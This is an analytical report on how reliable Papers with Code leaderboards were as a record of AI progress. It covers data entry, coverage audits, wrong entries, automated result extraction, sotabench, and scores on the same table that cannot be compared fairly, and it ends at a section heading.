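# Papers with Code leaderboards as a measure of AI progress: reliability and gaps

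## What Papers with Code recorded and how results got there

Papers with Code was a free website that collected machine learning papers, the code behind them and the test results they reported. It opened in 2018, belonged to Facebook (now Meta) from the end of 2019, and went offline in July 2025. Its best-known pages were tables that ranked AI systems by their scores on a given test. The tables covered thousands of tests and most rows had a date, so researchers and forecasters used them as a historical record of how fast AI was improving. The reliability of that record depends first on what each row contained and who added it.

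### One row of a leaderboard

A benchmark is a fixed test for AI systems, made of a task, a dataset and a scoring rule. For example, in image classification on ImageNet, scored by top-5 accuracy, a model makes five guesses at what each photograph shows and gets credit if the right label is among them. *AxCell* (Kardas, Czapla and colleagues, 2020), in which the Papers with Code team presented its software for extracting results from papers, defines a leaderboard by its task, dataset and metric name. Adding a score to this task-dataset-metric triple gives a result tuple, such as (Image Classification, ImageNet, Top 5 Accuracy, 0.971) for the model EfficientNet-B7. A page on the site could hold several leaderboards in this sense, because the table for one task and dataset had a column for each metric.

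A copy of the ImageNet table survives on a third-party rebuild of the site, as Papers With Code 2's *Image Classification on ImageNet*. Its top row looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Model | Florence-CoSwin-H |
| Top 5 accuracy | 99.02 |
| Extra training data | No |
| Paper | *Florence: A New Foundation Model for Computer Vision* |
| Date | 2021-11-22 |
| Code | (link) |

The state of the art (SOTA) is the best result reported on a benchmark up to a given date, so sorting the table by date instead of score shows how the SOTA changed over time. The rebuilt table has 26 rows, 22 of them dated. The earliest dated row is ResNeXt-101, at 94.7% in November 2016. Only four later rows beat every result before them: PNASNet-5 (96.2%, December 2017), BiT-L (98.46%, December 2019), Meta Pseudo Labels (98.8%, March 2020) and Florence.

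So a curve of "progress on ImageNet" can hang on five rows out of 26, and it doesn't take much to bend it. AlexNet and VGG, two of the landmark models of the 2010s, have no date in this copy and drop out. EfficientNet-B7, the site team's own textbook example, is not in it at all, though its 97.1% from 2019 would have set a record in the middle of what looks like a flat two years. (The rebuild may have lost the row; its absence from the copy doesn't prove that the original page lacked it.)

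*Evaluation Table Models*, a Papers with Code documentation page for programmers who read or wrote the tables through software, gives the fullest list of what a row could hold: scores, a free-text methodology field, a link to the paper, a date, a link to an outside source such as a competition, and a yes-or-no flag for extra training data, meaning data beyond what the benchmark supplies. A program that created a row had to send only the scores and the methodology. The paper link and date were optional, and the extra-data flag defaulted to "no".

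A "No" under extra training data can mean that somebody checked, or that nobody changed the default. The surviving row for Florence has "No", although its developers at Microsoft first trained it on about 900 million image-caption pairs from the web. The mistake may date from the original table or from the rebuild.

A row also had no field for the number of runs behind a result, who ran the test, or the prompt, which is the wording and worked examples that a tester gives a language model and which can shift its score. Contributors sometimes put details that had no field into the model's name. For example, the ImageNet table has an entry for "NNCLR (ResNet-50, multi-crop)" and another that ends in "200ep", for 200 passes through the training data. The link to an outside source was the closest thing to a sign that someone other than the developers had done the scoring. Without it, a reader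 had to open the paper, and in most cases would have found a self-reported result, a score published by the system's own developers.

The date attached to a result has two definitions. The programmers' documentation defines it as the date of the evaluation, while the file format for the site's downloadable data, set out in Papers with Code's *sota extractor*, defines it as the date the paper came out. Neither includes a field for the date someone added the row, so readers can't tell from the table alone whether a result was added within a week or by a volunteer three years later.

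### From paper to table

Anyone with an account could add a result to Papers with Code, and the site's tutorials for contributors described three ways to do it. The first was to open a paper's page, press "Edit" and fill in a results form. The second, for when that form did not appear, was to attach a task to the paper and then fill in a different form. The third was to open an existing leaderboard, press "Edit Leaderboard" and add a row with the model's name, the paper and the score, plus a new column if the table lacked the right metric.

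Papers with Code preferred results from conference papers, journal articles and preprints, but also accepted them from code repositories that documented the results and made them reproducible. It asked contributors to search for synonyms before creating a new task, so that the same task would not be listed under two names. The tutorials mention no moderator, no waiting period and no check of the entered score against the paper.

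People could submit results from papers they had not written, and these third parties contributed many of the entries, according to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026). In its first newsletter, Papers with Code thanked several volunteers by username for adding results, along with "hundreds of other contributors". The team knew the weakness of this arrangement. Kardas and colleagues say they built AxCell because human annotation is laborious and error-prone, "leading to omission or misreporting of paper results".

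AxCell reads a paper's LaTeX source, the typesetting file that most machine learning authors write in. The source was available for over 90% of the papers the team considered. AxCell first sorts the tables into main results, comparisons of variants of the paper's own method, and irrelevant tables. Next, it labels each cell as a dataset, a metric, the paper's own model, a competitor's model or something else. It then gathers clues about each number from the row and column, the caption, the passages that refer to the table, the abstract and the full text. For instance, "SST-2" in a caption points to the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a dataset of film reviews.

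The program weighs these clues by Bayes' rule, treating them as independent of one another. For each known leaderboard *k*,

P(*k* | clues) ∝ P(*k*) × P(clue 1 | *k*) × P(clue 2 | *k*) × …

AxCell gives less weight to clues that many datasets or metrics share, so "SST-2" counts for more than "acc". It can match results only to existing leaderboards on a fixed list, which had 3,445 entries in 2020. Finally, it discards weak matches and keeps only the paper's best score for each leaderboard.

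It also discards every score for a model that the paper did not itself introduce. This is sensible because most such scores are copied from earlier papers, but it also removes re-runs, in which one laboratory tests another's model under its own conditions. Re-runs are the closest thing to an outside check that an ordinary paper offers, so a record built with this filter leans towards self-reported results.

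Kardas and colleagues describe the software used on the site as semi-automatic, "aiding the human review", and by their account no extracted result went onto the site unseen. A user pointed at a cell in a paper's table, the software proposed the five most likely leaderboards for it, and the user picked one. The software recovered complete results far too unreliably to work alone. The same person entered and reviewed each result, so the review caught the software's errors but not that person's own mistakes.

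The site's team also imported whole tables using scrapers, small programs that copied existing lists. The lists were NLP-progress, a hand-made collection for language tasks; a set of results annotated by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group; and the pages of single benchmarks such as SQuAD, a question-answering test. The site's programming interface could also keep a table in step with an outside one. The site's documents describe no check on these rows beyond any that the original list had applied. SQuAD did have one, because its organisers score entries on hidden questions.

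Open editing left the tables vulnerable to vandalism. Around the end of 2022, one user complained that the data in the table for COCO, a leading object-detection benchmark, "has been maliciously deleted", and another asked how to find out who had edited their entries. Both messages appear in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / paperswithcode/paperswithcode-data issues and pull requests*, a copy of the public list where users reported problems with the site's data. These are users' reports, and the deletion may have been an accident.

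### Why analysts used it anyway

Papers with Code was far larger than any other leaderboard collection. It had more than 500 leaderboards in February 2019, according to Synced's *Papers With Code Adds State-of-the-Art Features* (2019). By the end of that year it had over 1,500, according to the founders' announcement, which the German science library TIB repeated in a blog post reproduced on home.social's *#papers-with-code*. By April 2020, the list behind AxCell had more than twice as many. Older collections each covered one field, a handful of tasks or a single benchmark, and the site had copied several of them.

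Anyone could also download the evaluation tables for free as a single file, called the data dump, under a licence that allowed reuse. Most studies of the site rely on that file. Without it, somebody comparing progress in translation with progress in image recognition would have had to read several hundred papers and copy out the numbers by hand.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, used the site's data to study what kind of research group advances the state of the art. They took 25 popular benchmarks, with about 2,000 results between them, and linked each result to its paper. Groups that spanned several institutions, mixed universities with companies and kept working on a benchmark over time were more likely to improve on the record. A study of this kind needs many results with dates and authors attached, and it can still be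 useful if some scores are wrong. Missing results are a bigger problem, because when nobody enters a record, the next group to arrive appears to have made the advance.

### Decline, closure and what survives

Papers with Code joined Facebook AI in December 2019, according to Meta AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020). The founders promised that it would stay a "neutral, open and free resource". The new owner invested in it for a while. AxCell dates from April 2020, and in the same month the site launched a checklist for research code that NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, built into its submission process.

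Signs of neglect appeared later, though some are stronger evidence than others. In the notes to its data dump, which Ecosyste.ms preserves, the site stated that it regenerated the files daily. Yet a user reported an outdated dump around late 2021, another asked in about March 2024 whether the dataset was "still maintained", and by October there were two more questions about how often it was updated. Of the eight problems that users filed between March and November 2024, five were still open at the end of that period. These reports don't show that updates had stopped, and the rebuilt ImageNet table includes a paper from February 2025, so somebody was still adding rows within months of the site's end.

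The harshest judgement comes from jeffreysmith, a user in the 2026 Hacker News discussion *Reviving Papers with Code*. He writes that he handled the acquisition at Facebook and managed the team afterwards. He says the company abandoned the original mission and "let the original community resource rot". If his account of his role is true, he is the best-placed witness on the subject, but he gives no dates and Meta's side is missing.

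In July 2025 the website began to fail. A user, aljohaniabeer, reported that it had been down for several days with a "502 Bad Gateway" error, a sign that a site's servers are not responding. According to Coursera's *papers with code*, the site formally closed on 24 July, and the next day Julien Chaumond, the technology chief of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced a successor with Meta. On 26 July users on the forum CSPaper noticed that the old address led to the project's GitHub page and that search and leaderboards were gone. A post by the library TIB on home.social says the Hugging Face announcement came about a month after the site disappeared. The two accounts agree only if TIB was counting from the first outages.

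Users' main complaint was that nobody had warned them. Arnaud asked on Hugging Face's forum, in *Missing dataset after PapersWithCode migration*, what would happen to the datasets the site had hosted, and found no announcement from either side. Requests to bring the website back appeared on GitHub alongside spam about cryptocurrency wallets and invitation codes. All ten entries in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / paperswithcode/paperswithcode issues and pull requests* were still open in February 2026. The spam dates from the closure or just after, so it is evidence that the project page was unattended but does not show how good the leaderboards were before then.

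López-Moreno and colleagues say the historical benchmark tables are "not fully recoverable", which seems too pessimistic about the scores themselves. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* offers five files: about 576,000 papers with abstracts, 300,000 links between papers and code, 15,000 datasets, 8,730 methods, and the evaluation tables. The evaluation tables file has only 2,250 rows, but that doesn't necessarily mean much was lost, because each top-level entry in the old file format is a task with all its datasets and leaderboards nested inside. The Open Research Knowledge Graph, a public database that the TIB runs, holds a separate, older copy, imported in 2021.

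These files are static. Niels, an engineer at Hugging Face, has since started a new site under the old name with its own, much smaller set of results (*Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, 2026). None of the five archived files is an edit history, so an analyst who finds a doubtful score in the old tables can check the paper but has no way to ask the person who entered it.

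## Audits of missing and wrong entries

Without an edit history, researchers have to test the old tables by comparing them with the papers. They have done this on a small scale for missing results. Most of the evidence on wrong entries comes from people who cleaned the data for another purpose and reported the errors they found.

### How many records the site missed

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) contains the main audit of coverage, meaning the share of published SOTA results that the site contained. The team was using the site's data to chart progress on thousands of benchmarks and wanted to know how complete the data was. They drew 20 datasets at random from the site, ten for language and ten for computer vision, and used Google Scholar to collect the 7,595 papers that introduced or cited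 them. They read a random sample of 365 papers, of which 14 (3.84%) reported a new SOTA result.

The estimate follows in two steps:

7,595 × 14/365 ≈ 291 papers expected to contain SOTA results

95 papers with SOTA results on the site / 291 ≈ 33%

So the site held about one in three of these papers. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 14 papers. The 95% confidence interval for 14 out of 365, using Wilson's method, which suits small proportions, is about 2.3% to 6.3%. That implies a total of 175 to 481 papers, of which the site's 95 would be 20% to 54%. This range doesn't include the added uncertainty from the random choice of 20 datasets.

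The published calculation makes sense only if the 14 include results that the site already had, but Ott and colleagues say they checked whether each result was SOTA at the time and "not currently covered by Papers With Code". If the 14 were only results that the site lacked, the 291 must be added to the 95, and coverage falls to 95/386, or about 25% (range 16% to 35%).

The estimate also has two opposing biases. The team drew its datasets from the site, which excluded benchmarks the site had never listed, so coverage of the whole field must be lower than the estimate. The team also judged whether each result was SOTA by comparing it with the site's table. Where the table lacked a record, a later, weaker result could be counted as a new record. That would inflate the number of missing records and understate the site's coverage.

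Ott and colleagues consider one third sufficient for "meaningful aggregated analyses", though they urge conferences and journals to encourage authors to submit their results. Their defense applies to questions like theirs, such as whether benchmarks in general saturate quickly. It is reasonable as long as the gaps in different tables don't all distort the results in the same way, but it doesn't justify relying on a single table to find out when models first passed 90%.

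Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) carried out a more favourable check for *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, their study of how researchers reuse datasets. They searched Papers with Code for 46,774 papers from ten leading conferences between 2015 and 2020. The site listed 58.9% of the papers, but these had received 89.3% of all the citations, so the missing papers were mostly little cited. Older papers were more likely to be missing, with 38.9% of those from 2015 listed and 68.8% of those from 2020. In every year, however, the listed papers accounted for at least 86% of citations.

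This check tests only whether a paper had a page on the site, which is a much easier standard to meet than having its results entered. The site collected papers automatically, and many pages never got a leaderboard row. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that their figures do not cover missing annotations within the papers the site did list. The two audits are therefore compatible, since the site could list most of the influential papers and still lack most of the records.

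### What missing records do to a trend

A toy calculation gives a sense of the damage. Suppose that volunteers enter each new record with probability one third, independently of all the others, and that the benchmark has a long history. The best score on display is then the latest record that somebody entered. The chance that exactly *k* newer records are missing is

P(*k*) = 1/3 × (2/3)^*k*

and the average of *k* is (1 − 1/3) / (1/3) = 2. The displayed best is on average two records behind the real one.

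| Records behind | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 2 | 15% |
| 3 or more | 30% |

If a new record arrives every four months, a table with one-third coverage runs about eight months, or two records, late on average. At the ends of the confidence interval, the average lag is four records with 20% coverage and a little under one with 54%.

A constant lag shifts the curve to the right without changing its long-run slope. But each visible jump now combines three real ones on average, so steady progress starts to look like plateaus separated by sudden leaps. Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 progress curves by shape, matching 460 to continuous growth, 378 to early saturation, and 241 to stagnation followed by a breakthrough. Some of those 241 breakthroughs may be several ordinary advances with the middle ones missing.

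Coverage that changes over time is worse because it also distorts the curve's slope. If coverage rises from 25% to 50%, the average lag shrinks from three records to one, and the curve gains two records' worth of apparent progress that came from data entry. The yearly figures from Koch's team suggest that coverage of papers rose, although coverage of results may not have. If coverage fell, for example because volunteers left, AI progress would appear to slow.

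Real tables differ from the toy example in several ways. A result that narrowly missed the record can still be in the table, so the gap in score is often smaller than the gap in records. Volunteers probably also favoured famous papers, which tend to bring larger gains. But entries are not independent. When a table's only maintainer stops updating it, every later record is missing and the lag keeps growing.

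### Faults in the entries that were there

To draw their curves, Ott and colleagues needed to know whether a higher value of each metric was better (as with accuracy) or worse (as with error rate). They found 662 metrics with a consistent direction in the site's data and another 87 (12% of the total) marked "higher is better" on some benchmarks and "lower is better" on others. The team attributed these conflicts to poor data quality and resolved them by hand.

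The fault is easy to overlook. A program that looks for the highest value in a column of error rates will pick the worst model as the state of the art, and the resulting curve will miss every later improvement. The 12% is a share of metric names, not of rows or leaderboards. *A curated, ontology-based, large-scale knowledge graph of artificial intelligence tasks and benchmarks* (Blagec, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) describes the Intelligence Task Ontology, a cleaned-up version of the site's data that includes the corrections. Anyone who starts from the raw data dump has to make the corrections again.

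Many tables also had too few results to show a trend. Of the 3,765 language and vision benchmarks for which Ott's team had at least one result, only 1,935 (51%) had results at three or more dates. To sort curves by shape, the team required at least five successive records spread over a year or more, which 654 benchmarks (17%) had. The team thinks that gaps in the data explain part of this, but that many benchmarks were in fact not widely adopted. Readers can't separate the two explanations using the tables alone, because a benchmark with six published results would show only two if volunteers entered one in three.

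Koch's team found another kind of fault in the links between papers and datasets. The site could link a paper to a dataset just because the paper mentioned the dataset's name several times. The team called these links noisy and dropped those where the paper and the dataset had no task in common. Some of the most popular datasets, including ImageNet and MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits), had no task label, so only 53% of the 92,874 recorded dataset uses involved a labelled dataset. Two team members then labelled the 90 most used datasets by hand. These faults affect anyone who uses the site to count how popular a benchmark was, but they don't affect scores.

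*Efficient Performance Tracking* (Şahinuç, Tran and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest published example of wrong leaderboard entries. It compares the Papers with Code entry for a 2018 paper by Xin and colleagues, on labelling the words in a sentence, with the results in the paper itself. The tasks include named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations) and text chunking (splitting a sentence into phrases).

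| Task | Dataset | Score in the paper | Fault on the site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named entity recognition | CoNLL-2003 English | 91.64 | None noted |
| Named entity recognition | CoNLL-2003 German | 79.43 | Missing |
| Named entity recognition | CoNLL-2002 Spanish | 86.68 | Missing |
| Named entity recognition | CoNLL-2002 Dutch | 87.81 | Missing |
| Text chunking | CoNLL-2000 | 95.29 | Under the wrong dataset, Penn Treebank |
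| Part-of-speech tagging | Penn Treebank | 97.58 | None noted |

Şahinuç and colleagues write that a large portion of community leaderboards are incomplete and that some contain incorrect information, but they give no rate for either problem. They give the example of one paper whose Papers with Code entry was missing half of its results and had one result on the wrong leaderboard. They may have picked this paper because its entry was unusually bad.

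None of these studies drew a random sample of rows and checked each one against its paper, so they don't establish the error rate of the live leaderboards. Checking 400 random rows by hand would be enough to estimate it to within about five percentage points.

### How well software reads results tables

A separate line of research scores extraction tools, such as the site's own AxCell. These percentages are easy to mistake for error rates in Papers with Code, but they do not measure how many rows on the site were wrong. They are relevant to whether software could fill the gaps, which matters more now that the site, relaunched in 2026, relies on AI extraction.

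To record the 91.64 in the table above correctly, a program has to establish that the score belongs to the paper's own model and not a competitor's, that the metric is the right one, that the dataset is the English part of CoNLL-2003, and that the score comes from the test data. A results table rarely states all of this. The dataset may appear only in the caption and the task only in the introduction.

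AxCell interpreted each table cell by searching the rest of the paper for the cell's text. It hid that text in the passages it found, so that it had to rely on context and could not just memorise common names. It also used layout, such as whether the cell was a heading or in bold.

Newer tools leave most of this to a large language model. Şahinuç and colleagues built one that converts the PDF to text and splits it into 2,000-character pieces. It retrieves the pieces that best match the query "Main task, datasets and evaluation metrics" and passes them to the model with the tables. The model lists the best results of the paper's own methods as tuples of task, dataset, metric and score. Another prompt maps each name onto a standard list, so that "NER" and "Named Entity Recognition" end up on the same leaderboard. The program then sorts the scores.

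The same team examined 58 wrong scores from the five papers on which its best model, GPT-4 Turbo, did worst. In 19 cases the model had taken a value from the wrong table, missed the best result, or confused the test set with the development set. Researchers use the development set to tune a model, so scores on it tend to be inflated. Another 18 errors came from confusion with material in the appendix. In the other 21 the model missed the result, and often got the task, dataset or metric wrong as well.

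Mismatched names also caused errors. For instance, a model sometimes mapped the English CoNLL-2003 dataset to the German one. Xin's system scored 91.64 in English and 79.43 in German, so this mistake would produce a false 12-point gain on the German leaderboard.

Researchers usually grade these tools by F1, which combines precision (the share of extracted results that are right) and recall (the share of the paper's results that the tool found):

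F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Under the strictest scoring, a result counts only if every part of the tuple is right. Kardas and colleagues (2020) tested AxCell on results that people had entered through the Papers with Code labelling interface. Şahinuç and colleagues hand-annotated 43 language-processing papers to build a new test set, SciLead. Timmer, Bölücü and Wan annotated the same 43 papers in more detail in *METALEAD* (2026).

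| Study | Test material | Tool or model | F1 on full tuples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kardas and colleagues | 516 papers, site annotations | AxCell | 28.7 |
| Şahinuç and colleagues | 36 of the 43 papers | AxCell | 19.3 |
| Şahinuç and colleagues | 43 papers, best results only | GPT-4 Turbo | 55.3 |
| Timmer, Bölücü and Wan | 43 papers, all results, more labels | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.9 |

AxCell's score of 28.7 was a big advance. On a smaller set of language papers, it scored 25.8, while the best earlier system scored 7.5. But the 28.7 covers only leaderboards on AxCell's fixed list, which accounted for 2,802 of the 5,406 results in the full test set. AxCell found 23% of those, or about 12% of all the results the human annotators had recorded.

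Volunteers on the site only had to find the right leaderboard among AxCell's five suggestions. Kardas and colleagues tested this matching step alone, on tables whose cells people had already labelled. With their fullest list of clue words, which combined automatic and manual entries, the five suggestions included the right leaderboard in 81% of cases for speech recognition and 97% for semantic segmentation (labelling each pixel of an image). These figures are closer to what volunteers experienced, but they are not error rates, because a volunteer could reject all five suggestions.

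That test is also circular because it treats the site's human annotations as the truth. Where a volunteer had made a mistake, the test penalized a program that read the paper correctly. Timmer, Wan and Hou (2025) show in their survey of the field, *A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards*, that many later test sets have the same weakness because they too derive from Papers with Code or from NLP-progress. SciLead avoids this weakness, but it has a small sample and a single annotator.

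On SciLead, GPT-4 Turbo had an F1 of about 90 for tasks, datasets and metrics individually, but only 69 for scores. It identified all 27 leaderboards but filled in only 52% of their results, even though it could choose from a full list of task, dataset and metric names. When some of those names were hidden, as would happen with a new benchmark, its F1 for complete entries (task, dataset, metric and score together) fell from 55 to 40.

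The 48.9 in the last row comes from a harder task, so it doesn't mean that extraction got worse. SciLead has 295 results, the best ones from each paper, while METALEAD has 3,568, including baselines and failed variants. On METALEAD, a model must also name the training dataset and say whether each result belongs to a baseline, the proposed method or a variation of it. Without a list of names to choose from, the best model, o4-mini, scored 30.

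Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 93 for the numbers alone, so it read nearly all of them correctly but made errors when labeling them. Strict marking accounts for part of the shortfall in overall scores, since some models wrote "CoNLL-2003 English (test)" where the answer key had "CoNLL-2003 English".

The averaging method alone can change a score by more than ten points. Timmer, Wan and Hou repeated one of the SciLead experiments and got a recall of 47.5 when they averaged over papers and 34.9 when they pooled all the results. The 28.7 for AxCell is a pooled figure, while the SciLead scores are averages over papers, so scores in the table can be safely compared only within a single study.

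These results probably understate what software can now do, because the strongest model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, dates from 2025 and today's models are much more capable. The results also come from a narrow set of papers. Şahinuç's team tried GPT-4 Turbo on newer language papers and a few medical ones, then checked 24 of the resulting leaderboards by hand. They found that 92% of the dataset names were right, but only 48% of the scores were.

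## Whether scores on one leaderboard were checked and comparable

A score can be misleading even if a volunteer copied it correctly. The developers may be the only people who ran the test, and the scores listed near it may come from an easier version of the test. Outsiders may be unable to repeat the result for a closed frontier model, because its weights are not public. Papers with Code made one serious attempt to check scores, in 2019, by running the models itself.

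### Sotabench

The team opened this service, called sotabench, in October 2019. A contributor added a short script to a GitHub repository to run the model on a standard dataset. Sotabench then ran the script for free on its own processors every time the repository changed. According to Papers with Code's documentation, contributors who gave the model's name and its paper got a direct comparison with the published score. Each benchmark had its own error range for deciding whether a model matched its developers' claim, according to Dynamically Typed's *Papers with Code sotabench*, a newsletter item from the launch.

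A match showed that the released code worked and gave roughly the advertised accuracy. But the contributor wrote the script, and the answers to ImageNet's validation images are public, so a dishonest contributor could have written a script that submitted the correct answers. Reddit users raised this risk at once, according to Synced's *Sotabench* (2019), though Synced thought cheats would be easy to spot on a public platform. The SQuAD tests used the public development questions rather than the organisers' hidden ones, so even an honest score was not comparable with the official ranking.

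Sotabench also covered very little. It opened with eight benchmarks, about half a percent of the 1,500 leaderboards the main site was approaching. Three of the eight were for translation and two were versions of SQuAD. The list of supported datasets in Papers with Code's *sotabench-eval* (2019), the software that contributors installed, includes only one family of tests that was missing at launch (ADE20K, for labelling the pixels of an image).

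It is unclear when or why the service ended. The software was last changed in March 2024, but that doesn't prove anyone was still running models then. Priorities may have changed after Facebook bought the site, two months after the launch, and running ever larger models must have become more expensive. Either could explain why the service ended, but both explanations are guesses.

Re-running published algorithms can reveal unfair comparisons as well as wrong scores. López-Moreno and colleagues cite a re-evaluation of 18 recommendation algorithms from top conferences. The testers could reproduce only seven, and simple heuristics beat six of those. A service like sotabench would have passed all seven, because their code gave the reported results. But the original papers had compared them with weak or badly tuned baselines, and a leaderboard built from such papers shows progress where there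 may be none. Eighteen algorithms from one field are too few to estimate how common these problems are across machine learning.

### Different tests in the same table

The clearest examples of unequal conditions come from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Here are some of the rows for GPT-4 in OpenCodePapers' *math word problem solving on math*, a surviving copy of the table:

| Entry | Score | Date in the table |
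| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 42.5 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4 with a series of hints | 53.9 | April 2023 |
| GPT-4 code version, not using code | 60.8 | August 2023 |
| The same, using code | 69.7 | August 2023 |
| The same, checking its answers with code | 73.5 | August 2023 |
| The same, with a vote over 16 attempts | 84.3 | August 2023 |

The last four rows come from a single paper, so nearly all of the 23.5 points between them are due to the method and not to a better model. The jump from 42.5 is harder to interpret because OpenAI had updated GPT-4 in the meantime. Letting the same system write programs and try each problem 16 times accounts for much of what would look like a huge five-month advance in AI on a plot of the best score by date.

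Google's Minerva 62B causes a worse problem. It scores 27.6% with a single answer, 43.4% when the most common of 64 answers counts, and 64.9% under "maj5@256", where the model produces 256 solutions and gets credit if any of its five most common answers is right. That last score isn't comparable with scores based on one final answer. In a table sorted by date, however, it remains the record from June 2022 until August 2023, so the first GPT-4 results don't appear as progress. Without it, the record in June 2022 is 50.3%, which GPT-4 passes the following spring.

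Papers with Code had a flag for results that used extra training data, and some forecasting questions relied on it to exclude results. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the flag was inconsistent even for identical results. The table lists Google's PaLM 540B at 74.4% twice, once flagged and once not, and does the same for its scores of 56.5% and 17.9%. A filter on the flag would keep one copy of each of these results and drop the other.

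Other differences appear only in the model's name, if at all. OpenCodePapers' *multi task language understanding on mmlu* lists LLaMA 65B at 63.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, and at 68.9% after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the kind of task in the test). An entry based on Mistral's small 7B model scored 96.4% on GSM8K, above plain GPT-4. Its name includes "Smart Ensemble", a combination of several models or outputs, but the entry has no paper explaining the combination. One Llama 2 row, at 61%, covers only the first 100 questions, so its margin of error from chance alone is about ten points either way.

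The choice of run leaves no trace in the table. Suppose that repeated training runs of one method vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A team that reports the best of five runs will on average exceed the method's true mean by

1.16 × 0.5 ≈ 0.6 points

and with 20 runs the excess is about 0.9. On a crowded table, that can be enough for a new record.

Even rows for the same model with the same label can show different scores. The MMLU table lists Mistral 7B at 60.1%, from the model's own paper, and at 62.5%, from a paper the same company published three months later. Both rows are labelled "5-shot", meaning the prompt contained five worked examples. The table doesn't explain the difference.

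Larger gaps appear when outsiders do the testing. Google reported 71.8% for Gemini Pro on MMLU with five examples, while Akter and colleagues measured 65.22%, according to Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024). The leaderboard lists Google's figure, which puts Gemini Pro ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo at 70.0%, but the outside figure would put it behind. That doesn't settle which model was better, because the 70.0% is also self-reported and might have been lower in an outside test.

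Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the HELM leaderboards, says part of the problem is that developers often did not report the exact instructions and examples in their prompts, so nobody could repeat the test faithfully. It also criticises Google for comparing Gemini Ultra's 90.04% with GPT-4's five-example score, because Gemini Ultra's result came from a more elaborate method based on written-out reasoning. With five examples, Gemini Ultra got 83.7%.

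Papers with Code's volunteers handled this case well. HyperAI's *Multi Task Language Understanding On Mmlu*, another copy of the table, lists Gemini Ultra's ordinary score of 83.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 88.7%, both from prompts with five examples. The site There's An AI For That, which collects developers' figures, lists 90.0% and 90.4% for the same two models under other prompts. Claude's lead is therefore 5.0 points in one list and 0.4 in the other, although every number was copied correctly.

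### Closed models after 2022

Critics could reasonably suspect that a site built around papers and code missed the leading commercial models. The main coverage audit, by Ott's team, can't settle this because it predates most of those models. The surviving copies of four popular tables give a mixed answer:

| Benchmark | Closed models listed | Notable absences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Instant 1.1, Claude 3 Haiku and Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini Pro and Ultra | GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus |
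| MATH | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and Ultra, Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o, every Claude model |
| GSM8K | GPT-4, PaLM 2, Claude 1.3 to 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini Pro | GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra |
| ARC-Challenge (school science questions) | GPT-4, PaLM 2, Claude 1.3 and 2 | Newer closed models in the top rows |

Closed models from 2023 are fairly well represented. They hold the first two places in HyperAI's *Common Sense Reasoning On Arc Challenge*, where GPT-4 leads with 96.4%. Fourth place belongs to a model listed as "StupidLLM", with 91.03% and no paper. Coverage of 2024 models is less complete. Some models may be missing only because rows were lost in copying, since the OpenCodePapers copy of MMLU lacks rows that HyperAI has, and the OpenCodePapers MATH table may have lost some too.

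GPT-4's absence from the MMLU leaderboard is the most serious omission. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model a score of 86.4%, far above its predecessors. The earliest model in HyperAI's copy of the leaderboard to exceed that score is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. Anyone using this table to find when AI first passed 86% on MMLU would get a date 15 months too late.

The pattern of gaps also suggests that some of the missing scores may have been entered and later lost. The MMLU table has the two weaker Claude 3 models, Haiku and Sonnet, but not Opus, and it has GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4. A volunteer copying the Haiku and Sonnet scores from Anthropic's document would have seen the Opus score beside them, and the GSM8K table does have all three. Somebody may have deleted or overwritten the top MMLU results, or they may be missing only from the copies.

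Other rows in the table show signs of tampering or carelessness. One is named "GPT-4 o1(300b)", which matches no OpenAI model. Another, "chatgpt/gpt3.5(20B)", links to a paper from March 2022, months before ChatGPT existed, and has the 67.5% that the paper reported for DeepMind's Chinchilla. A third, "llama 2(65b)", has a result from October 2022, nine months before Llama 2 came out.

The dates in the tables don't show how late volunteers added a closed model, and some are earlier than the model's release. The MATH table dates a GPT-4 result to November 2022, four months before the model's release, because the row links to the paper that introduced the prompting technique. On GSM8K, the date for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is two days before its launch. Dates can also be too late. The MMLU row for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from July 2024, links to a paper from December.

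HyperAI's list of results linked to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* covers 26 leaderboards, but most are for small or new benchmarks, such as tests of medical concepts or of finding one image among many. Researchers who publish a new test usually run a few well-known models through the developers' paid services, and those scores then reached the site. As a result, closed models were easier to find on obscure leaderboards than on some of the famous ones that analysts watched.

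Several causes probably contributed, though the evidence for them is indirect. Developers increasingly announced results in blog posts and system cards, the safety and performance documents that accompany a model. Papers with Code accepted these as sources. For example, OpenCodePapers' *arithmetic reasoning on gsm8k* links a Claude 1.3 score to Anthropic's model card. But the Papers with Code extraction software needed a paper's LaTeX source, so a volunteer had to find the document and type in the numbers. A company with a famous product also gained less from a leaderboard entry than an unknown research group did. Newer benchmarks often had their own rankings, so there was less reason to maintain a second table elsewhere. The lack of public code was probably a smaller obstacle, since a leaderboard entry didn't require it.

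### Faults elsewhere, and the case for reported scores

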